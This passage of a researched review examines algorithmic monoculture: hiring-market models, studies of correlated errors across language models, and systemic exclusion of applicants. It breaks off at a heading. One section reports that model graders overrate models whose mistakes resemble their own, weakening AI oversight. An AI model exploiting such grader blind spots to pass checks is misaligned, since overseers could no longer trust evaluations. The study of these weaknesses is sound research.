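In the example, each firm loses less than half a percent, and the trap exists only if the algorithm's *q* lies between about 0.450 and 0.468. If the algorithm were more accurate than that, both firms would adopt it and gain. If it were less accurate, but still better than staff, a firm whose rival used it would rather keep its staff.

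Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a trap of this kind exists whenever two conditions hold for a firm that hires second. The firm must prefer an independent ranking to an equally accurate one that its rival already used, and it must do better when the rival that hired first is less accurate.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. The condition about fresh rankings implies that a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own staff. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, each of two firms sharing the algorithm does as well as a firm that uses staff against a rival with the algorithm. The condition about weaker rivals implies that both firms would do better if both used staff. With a slightly better algorithm, both firms strictly prefer to use it but still do worse than if both used staff. This is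 why 1.236 falls between 1.229 and 1.241 in the worked example.

The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold when firms score three candidates with errors that follow a normal (bell-curve) or Laplace distribution. With Laplace errors and fifteen candidates, however, the preference for a fresh ranking can fail. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another common ranking model, the late firm does equally well with a fresh ranking or a shared one, and each firm does best with the most accurate ranking available.

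The losses the paper reports are mostly small too. In a case with normally distributed errors and three candidates, the two firms' combined result is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of a possible 0.552. Losses can be much larger if a bad hire costs more than it brings in, and Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which the firms' combined result turns from a gain to a loss.

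The paper proves only that shared algorithms can make decisions worse, even when every firm acts sensibly. Whether they do in a given market depends on how much better the algorithm is and on what its errors look like.

### Many employers and many applicants

With more firms, the difference can be far larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) studies a market with many firms and applicants, where each applicant takes the offer they most prefer. Each firm scores an applicant as the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms share the same error for a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own.

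As the number of firms grows, the polyculture hires almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm's own scoring is poor, while the monoculture makes mistakes as often as before. An applicant gets a job if their highest score from any firm clears a common cutoff, so the result depends on each applicant's highest score, not their average. If errors range evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and there are 25 firms, nearly everyone's highest error is close to 0.46. This raises almost everyone's highest score by about the same amount, so true ability decides who is hired.

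This depends on very large errors being rare. If a few scores are far too high, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects whether they benefited from one of those errors. In later work, Peng and Garg found that the result then reverses. With long-tailed errors and many firms, a polyculture hires more or less at random.

In Peng and Garg's model, applicants are better off on average under monoculture. Anyone whose shared score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and takes their favourite, whereas under polyculture many people get an offer only from firms they like less. The number of people hired is the same in both cases because the number of jobs is fixed. Some strong applicants are worse off under monoculture, since one bad score shuts them out everywhere. Under polyculture, people also benefit from sending out more applications, because each one is another chance at an offer,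 and Peng and Garg note that US applicants who apply to many colleges are more likely to have attended private high schools.

The theory was tested in simulated markets built from census data. Five firms with 1,000 jobs each tried to pick out high earners, using simple prediction models that used only two facts about each person. In 47 of 50 trials with Texas data, firms that used five different models chose more accurately than firms that all shared one model, whichever of the five they shared. The same was true in only 19 trials with California data, although the five-model market was more accurate than the average single-model market in 44. In all 50 Texas trials, applicants got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model.

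The proofs assume that all firms are the same size and equally popular with applicants overall, though simulations suggest that the results still hold if some firms are more popular. The comparison also assumes that firms' errors are completely independent under polyculture and that firms cannot opt out under monoculture.

### A limit on the damage

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, proves that if firms can choose their source of advice, the combined value of the people hired is always at least half of what the best possible use of the available advice would achieve. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable total divided by the worst total that can persist when no firm gains by changing its own choice. In the worked example it is only 2.505/2.472, or about 1.014.

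The argument compares the hires in a stable outcome with those in the best arrangement. If firms that move earlier in the stable outcome take at least half the value each firm would have got in the best arrangement, those candidates still get hired, so the stable outcome contains at least half of the best total. Otherwise, at least half the value is still available when each firm's turn comes. A firm could then collect its part by switching to the adviser it would have used in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

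The bound holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private advisers, but it assumes that candidates are worth the same to every firm, that none is worth less than zero, and that different advisers make independent errors. Most importantly, it assumes that every adviser is at least as likely to rank the better of two candidates above the other as below it, however it ranks the rest. An adviser that systematically marks down some group of people may violate this last assumption. If the correct order of two candidates can be as little as 80% as likely as the reverse, the bound rises from 2 to about 2.56. If advisers can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

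Kleinberg and colleagues find their result reassuring, but a factor of 2 still allows a market to waste half of its potential value, and it limits the worst case without estimating the usual one. Their worst case is contrived, though. Nearly all candidates are worthless, and firms can choose between a shared source that always identifies the best person and one that shortlists the best two without ranking them. All the firms try to hire the best person, and the runner-up goes unhired. In the better outcome, every firm also relies on the same source, the one with the shortlist, so the waste comes more from competition than from a lack of independent opinions.

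### People make the same mistakes too

All the comparisons so far treat people's errors as independent, which makes human judgement look better than it is. Hedden and Raghavan object that these errors are not independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and they do so at one company after another.

However many people one consults, the variance of their average never falls below *rs*², where *r* is the correlation between their errors and *s* is one person's typical error. If *r* is 0.3, a single shared model will be more accurate than the average of any number of people if its typical error is less than about 55% of a person's. The effect of switching to AI therefore depends on how correlated people's errors were before the switch as well as after it.

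Another reply is that one algorithm can combine many separate assessments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms used one shared score, their own separate scores, or the average of all the separate scores. Firms that shared the average hired the best people, followed closely by firms with separate scores, and firms with a single shared score did worst. The average brings everything the firms collectively know to each hiring decision, whereas a firm using its own score draws on only a small part of that knowledge.

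But someone still has to produce the separate scores. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that all that information may not be worth collecting, though they expect firms to look for it when they can profit by finding good candidates everyone else has missed. Averaging five AI models is cheaper, but if their errors are correlated at 0.8, averaging lowers the variance by only 16%.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that people in a monoculture may stop learning. Their model resembles a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where each person in turn plays whichever has paid better so far. If the better machine happens to pay badly at first, people stop playing it and never find out they were wrong. Under monoculture everyone consults the same record, so one unlucky start can mislead them all. When several groups keep separate records, as in a polyculture,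 some of them will probably keep trying the better machine. In simulations of 1,000 plays, the shared record was worse at revealing which machine was better.

Something similar could happen with an assistant that always recommends the best-reviewed plumber. A good plumber with two bad early reviews might get no more customers, and so no chance of better reviews. An algorithm can avoid this by sometimes recommending plumbers whose quality is uncertain, but few people want to be sent to one for the benefit of later customers.

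### Who would choose to be different

In the hiring model, sharing an algorithm at least harms the firms that do it, by lowering the quality of their own staff. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash or a tax form has even less reason to avoid the model everyone else uses. They get the full benefit of the most accurate model, and if their reliance makes society's errors slightly more correlated, almost all of the harm falls on other people. Telling them about monoculture would not change this incentive.

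Choosing differently from others does have advantages in some situations. An investor who acts on the same forecast as everyone else has no edge, and an employer may find a bargain among candidates that its competitors' software rejects. People seem able to respond to such incentives, but AI agents acting for them may not. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that models show by default from similarity that they adopt because it is rewarded, and tests for both with coordination games. According to a summary of these experiments in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models kept making similar choices even when the games rewarded different ones, whereas human players diverged.

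## How often different companies' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using data from two public leaderboards that put the same multiple-choice questions to many models. One, run by the company Hugging Face, supplied 349 mostly open-weight models and 12,032 questions, usually with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, supplied 71 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 questions with four options.

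### When both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would match 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 33% of the time on HELM. The actual averages were 42% and 60%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

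A user who compares two typical HELM models would see them disagree in 40% of the cases where both are wrong. In the other 60%, the models would give the same wrong answer, which would look like confirmation.

A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Independent training would be unlikely to produce such a match, so the models may have an undisclosed common origin, or the leaderboard may contain a recording error.

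The researchers used a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. It estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement, with the other features held fixed. The table gives the rates of matching wrong answers calculated from these estimates.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
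| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | 54% | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate, nothing in common | 45% | 74% |

On HELM, how often two models make the same mistakes depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Two strong models from rival companies share mistakes more often than two average models from the same company. Common origins matter more on Hugging Face, where two unrelated models would have to be about two standard deviations above average in accuracy to share mistakes as often as two average models with the same company and architecture. This is probably partly because many models on Hugging Face are adapted from the same few base models.

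The HELM result is the more worrying of the two for ordinary users, because most people use assistants that run on strong models. But there are less worrying explanations for it, involving the questions that strong models still get wrong.

### Models that grade other models

Developers often have one model mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect these marks by using one model's answers as the answer key.

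In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, a grader model marks a weaker model against its own answers. The grader gets 800 right and the weaker model gets 600 right, with both right on 550 and both wrong on 150. The weaker model loses credit for the 50 questions that it got right and the grader got wrong. If the two match by chance on a third of their joint errors, it also gains 50 marks for wrong answers, so its score is still 600. If they match on 60% of them, it gains 90 marks and scores 640. A model better than the grader can score too low, since a perfect set of answers would score only 800.

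In the HELM data, every grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested a more realistic kind of grading, in which nine models judged without an answer key whether written answers from 39 models were right. Graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because capable models both resemble capable graders and give better answers. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader.

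In one case, the grader Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family that had got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It also accepted 67% of the answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which had got 51% right on the multiple-choice versions. When people ask a second assistant to check the first one's work, it could likewise accept wrong answers, even if different companies made the two.

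Similarity between models is also a disadvantage for developers who train one model on another's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the smaller one made different mistakes, so a less accurate model can still be useful for training if it has knowledge the larger one lacks. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

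### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues measure similarity with an index called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right 64% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time, and a third of those wrong answers match, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, the CAPA index is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Where possible, the index also uses the probabilities models assign to each option, so two models split 51–49 in opposite directions count as similar.

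The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues also found this trend using a different measure, but the two studies are not fully independent, since both relied heavily on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Both also used a simple null model, which allowed for each model's overall accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions.

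### What difficulty can explain

Two models can often fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Suppose each model is right on 95% of the easy half of a test and 45% of the hard half, and their errors within each half are independent. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so under a null model that ignores difficulty, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. But they are both wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 30.25% of the hard ones, which averages to about 15%.

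Independent models can also give matching wrong answers because one wrong option is more popular than the others. If 80% of the wrong answers to a question fall on one of its three wrong options and 10% on each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will match 66% of the time, which is more than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, tested how much of the measured agreement such effects could explain. Garg was also one of the researchers behind the Kim study, and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture in hiring. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In their version,

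probability that model *j* gets item *i* right = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier items, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 93% chance of answering an easy item with *d* = 1 correctly and a 31% chance for a hard one with *d* = −1.

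To account for tempting wrong answers, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A model succeeds on an item by choosing the option if it is right or avoiding it if it is wrong. They then subtracted the predicted probability of success from each actual result and checked whether the differences were correlated across models. Any correlation would be agreement that model ability and item difficulty could not explain.

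When the method allowed for differences in item difficulty, the correlations on both leaderboards were far smaller than under the earlier measures, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. When the researchers used the same method but treated all items as equally difficult, the correlations were slightly higher than under the earlier measures. The drop therefore came from allowing for difficulty, not from using a more elaborate method.

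*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) also found little pattern in models' errors after accounting for overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters. This preference was the largest pattern beyond skill among the 24 models, though it depended heavily on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, a marginal pattern beyond skill remained, which Ali traced to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Some agreement on multiple-choice tests may therefore reflect how models guess between options, which wouldn't carry over to open-ended questions, such as someone asking about a rash.

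### How a uniform group hides its uniformity

These results don't show that the models are independent, because question difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers. If every model in a study fails a question, the method counts the question as hard. The models might all have failed because they had learned the same falsehood, but this could show up only if the study included a model that got the question right.

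Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on HELM. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, the method found almost no excess correlation among them. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 57 simple models they trained to predict from census data whether people earned over $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated until the researchers added other types of model and, finally, 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

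A null model can also be so flexible that it explains away any correlation. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes the AI models look independent. Their proof gives each question a hidden type that specifies exactly which AI models will get it right, so no correlation remains once the type is known. They also let the AI models have many kinds of ability instead of one, and the remaining correlations shrank towards zero as they raised the number of kinds to 64.

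Choosing a null model therefore requires deciding which causes of agreement don't count as monoculture. A question that needs ten steps of algebra is hard for anyone, so shared failure on it is weak evidence of monoculture. Models may also share a failure because an outdated rule appears on thousands of web pages. Item response theory treats both questions as difficult, but the second is difficult because the models have common sources, which is what monoculture research is trying to detect.

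Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models in HELM were really independent or formed a monoculture too uniform to detect. The Hugging Face results were clearer. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. These corresponded to the models' origins, such as who had contributed them and which family they belonged to, rather than to accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that these models form a monoculture to some extent.

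### Forecasts that share an outcome

Forecasting seems to avoid the problem of tempting options, since the model gives a probability instead of choosing an answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint by Theodor Spiro, used 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known by the end of 2025. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event, and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

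The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Some models' training data might have included the outcomes, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The mean correlation was then 0.78. He concluded that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared misjudgement than it may seem, because all forecasters' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 50% on every question, and two forecasters each say 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, and the noise adds 0.04 to each. The errors then have a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 0.29, so their correlation is 0.25/0.29,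 or 0.86, even though the forecasters share no misjudgement. Two perfect forecasters, who would always say 50%, would have errors with a correlation of 1.

Spiro's data allow a rough correction for shared luck. The Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the crowd's forecasts were the true probabilities, shared luck would account for about two-thirds of the covariance between the models' errors, and the remaining errors would correlate at about 0.5. That figure may still overstate shared misjudgement, because the crowd may have seen news that none of the models had. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but he takes that range from earlier research and doesn't calculate it for these questions.

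The same difficulty affects a smaller part of the Kim study, in which 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each model's error was its score minus a human rating, and the typical correlation between models' errors was about 0.65. If the person who rated a résumé was unusually harsh, every model appears too generous on that résumé.

All three models in Spiro's study overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared mistake than the correlation, which leaves it out because it measures only how errors vary around each model's own average.

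### Have human forecasters picked up the errors?

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd's forecasts moved somewhat in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But the correct answers lay in much the same direction, so the crowd could have moved that way by following the news.

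After he allowed for this, hardly any effect of the models remained. For every 10 points by which the models' forecast differed from the crowd's earlier one, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). Spiro estimated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably.

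The timing weakens the test further. The later forecasts came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters could have built a habit of consulting it, and Spiro compared those forecasts with the opinions of models that didn't exist yet. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters with a record to protect, and the site reports a median, which would hardly change if a few people copied an assistant. The result is therefore very little evidence of how people in general respond to an assistant's mistakes.

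### Newer models

All the models in these leaderboard studies and in Spiro's study are at least a generation older than the assistants of late 2026. Some research covers newer models, but it is narrower or mixes them with older ones.

The broadest test is *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Tieman and Markou. It covers 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, on ten sets of questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, the researchers used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, then checked whether the pair gave the same wrong answers more often than that estimate predicted. Pairs exceeded the prediction by between 0.09 and 0.17 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible.

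This baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for question difficulty, because it predicts how often both models will be wrong from their overall error rates. The two independent models in the example above, which are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, would score about 0.11 on this scale if they matched on 60% of their joint errors. Question difficulty could therefore explain most of the average excess.

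Tieman and Markou also had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how many patterns of wording each pair shared by testing how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. The pairs that wrote most alike had about twice as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that wrote least alike. The link held on all ten sets of questions after the researchers allowed for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. Hard questions should affect all pairs of equally capable models in roughly the same way, so the differences between pairs seem to come partly from the models themselves.

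*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found much higher correlations on a narrow statistical task, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models guessed regression coefficients. Across 34 coefficients, the errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.96 and 0.99. A shared confusion seems to explain part of this. A regression coefficient describes the effect of one factor with the others held fixed, but the models' guesses erred towards the simple association between that factor and the result. When the study removed errors of this kind, the correlations on the real datasets fell. The sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about models in general, but it does show that models from rival companies can share a misunderstanding as well as a wrong fact.

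### Why the models agree

Shared training text is the most obvious cause of shared mistakes, and the results in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* are consistent with this. Different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, and the errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families. The cause must therefore be common to most families, but it could be the questions themselves as well as the training text.

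If models learned their mistakes from human writing, they should repeat mistakes that people made before them. Spiro tested this by comparing the models' average bias on five topics with the Metaculus crowd's. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for instance, both the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 points. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro takes this to mean that the models inherited human biases and that forecasters may later have corrected theirs.

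Five topics are too few to support that conclusion, and Spiro's own test shows that a change of this size could easily be chance. People and models may also look alike because they were scored against the same outcomes. If an unusual number of technology questions happened to resolve as no, both would seem too optimistic about technology. The models' biases appear to be averages over both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one, which would make the models look more like the earlier crowd.

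Similar training methods may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency for more accurate models to be more similar was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to follow requests. Architecture seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues also looked at Mamba, which has a very different design from the transformer that most language models use, and concluded that a different design may not be enough to make errors more varied. The "architecture" effect in the Kim study doesn't contradict this, because models listed under the same architecture often also share a base model and its training data.

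Copying, through a common base model or distillation, is the clearest cause of shared mistakes in individual cases, but its overall effect is the hardest to measure. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer to limit this effect, but that doesn't rule out distillation between companies, which developers rarely disclose. None of these studies estimates how much of the agreement comes from copying.

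Models may also become more alike because they are all becoming more accurate. Agreement on right answers is harmless, but strong models no longer fail on easy questions, so most of their remaining failures are on questions that are hard for everyone or that have a mistake in the answer key. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 50 have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two excellent models give the true answer to all 50, and each makes another 50 real mistakes at random on the rest. Both models are marked wrong on about 53 questions, and they give the same answer on about 51 of those. They would seem to make nearly identical errors, although 50 of those matching answers are correct.

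Faulty answer keys can't be the whole explanation. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not the main reason similarity rises with accuracy. Jo and colleagues could still be right that difficulty accounts for much of the agreement at every level of accuracy.

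To separate these causes, researchers would need an experiment that changes one of them, such as the training text, and keeps the rest the same. Goel and colleagues point out that even a simpler experiment, making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, is still an open problem.

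## What happens when institutions decide with the same models

When similar models decide who gets a job, a loan or a diagnosis, the same person can lose out everywhere. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If each company rejects a different two, every candidate is still accepted by at least two companies. If all three reject the same two, no company accepts those two, though each company's error rate is still 20%. *Systemic exclusion* is the rejection of one person by every institution in a market because the institutions all judge alike.

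### Why exclusion can wrong someone

The best-known argument that systemic exclusion can be morally wrong comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They first concede that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces, though foolish, doesn't wrong the people he turns away, because nobody has a general right that employers pursue their own interests competently. They also hold that rejecting people for their race does wrong them, but not because it is arbitrary.

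Someone who fails one employer's shoelace test can apply elsewhere. If every employer buys software with the same silly rule, they all reject her, and she loses something most moral theories treat as important. Creel and Hellman hold that a loss this large needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not be justified enough, since its only justification is that it serves the employers. On this view, the wrong depends on how many opportunities a rule closes off and how much they matter, so it can exist even when each employer's decision is defensible.

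Software can learn arbitrary rules that nobody chose. One system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from chest scans had learned to spot scans from portable machines. Those machines stamped the word "PORTABLE" on the image, and staff used them more often on the sickest patients. If companies train on the same few datasets, their systems may all learn the same arbitrary rule. Checks for bias usually compare groups, so a system can pass them even if it keeps misjudging one individual.

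### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply, as Peng and Garg did, that a shared algorithm leaves no more people out of work if the number of jobs is fixed. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up jobless either way. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past the software to a human reader is worth much to someone who still doesn't get the job.

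They also do not accept that separate algorithms must be safer for minorities. Ninety different algorithms are unlikely to all rank the members of one group last, but people can end up jobless without being last on any list. Someone every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm's first choice is a different person. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any ten people are as likely to be left out with a shared algorithm as with separate ones. Sharing is riskier if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, and safer if none does.

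The point about a fixed number of jobs fits hiring better than lending, because a bank can often lend to everyone who passes its test. How long the same people stay excluded also matters. Suppose the same 100 equally good candidates compete for 90 jobs each year. If the firms' judgements vary at random from year to year, each candidate has a 10% chance of missing out in a given year and a 0.1% chance of missing out three years running. If the firms all use one algorithm that never changes, the same ten people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms often experiment with their algorithms, but this helps only if the new version ranks those ten people differently.

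### Failures of systems in use

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues measure systemic exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems would both fail 2% of people by chance but both fail 6%, the score is 3.

They first tested whether shared training data raises this score, using simple models that predicted facts such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although both sets of models had almost identical error rates. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

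Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. For photographs, systems built on OpenAI's image model CLIP had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch, so a shared component can sometimes reduce systemic exclusion. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

Toups and colleagues then looked at commercial systems for recognizing facial emotions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. On all eleven datasets, the three systems available for the task all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, all three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected from their individual error rates.

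Updates to these systems did little for the people whom all of them failed. When a system improved between 2020 and 2022, on average only 10% of its improvement came on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, though these were 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 such cases in a set of Chinese reviews but got wrong another 78 that it had previously got right.

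Hard cases explain part of this. The systems were more likely to all fail on photographs that human labellers disagreed about, but they also all failed on some that nearly all the labellers agreed on. If the systems' errors were independent, about a quarter of the cases would have to be around 3.5 times as hard as average to produce these results. Toups and colleagues consider that extreme, though it doesn't seem impossible, since question difficulty can explain much of the agreement between language models. They also point out that the cause of the shared failures makes no difference to the person whom every system fails.

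People's errors can be just as correlated as models' errors. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than those of two AI models. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour.

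### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and recommends people who play like an employer's current staff. Pymetrics usually built a separate model for each position, but 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that shared the model.

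Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if decisions were independent at that rate, about 0.02% of people would be rejected all ten times. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others. In the researchers' simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Every applicant would have passed at least one model if they had applied for every position.

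The study also compared these results with an experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited evidence that algorithms are more uniform than ordinary employers, because researchers gave the experiment's invented applicants broadly similar qualifications, whereas real applicants differ a great deal. Even employers who agreed completely about who was qualified could have looked independent in the experiment.

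The pymetrics data can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because the study didn't test whether the games predict good work. The software's recommendations were also not final decisions, though the researchers think few employers would have looked at anyone it turned down, given an average of 2,404 applications per position.

The results for racial groups depended on whether all applications were counted together or each position was counted separately. US guidelines treat it as a warning sign of discrimination when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes this test. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% of them failed for Black applicants.

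Employers have differed in how biased they are. Another analysis of large US firms, cited in the 2022 paper, attributed 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of the firms, so an applicant who faced bias at one firm could do better at another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that if language models similar to one another made these decisions instead, they would create a new pattern of exclusion rather than continue the old one.

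### How much of the agreement is about merit

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, all the firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. When 20 firms chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). If they had all used one model, it would have been 75%. Exclusion rose slightly above 20% when firms used only the newest models or only models from one company.

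In this simulation, a firm that ranks people independently ranks them at random, so the gap between 20% and 0.3% does not measure error. Twenty firms that judged merit perfectly would all interview the same 15 people and exclude the other 75%.

The study doesn't separate agreement about merit from shared error, but its data allow a rough estimate. The models' scores typically had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings of the same résumés. If the models agreed only because they all tracked merit as the raters judged it, two models' scores would correlate at about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. They actually correlated at about 0.64, so merit could explain a little over half of the agreement. Noise in the human ratings would raise that share. If noise made up 30% of the ratings' variance, merit could account for 0.51 of the 0.64, or about four-fifths. Either way, the models seem to share some judgements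 unrelated to merit, but these probably explain less than half of their agreement.

Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which each firm had one job to fill, so the models no longer affected how many people were hired. Applicants who found work liked their jobs most when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired when firms shared a model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models agreed with each other more, so an employer can gain more from an accurate model than from an unusual one.

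### Public agencies

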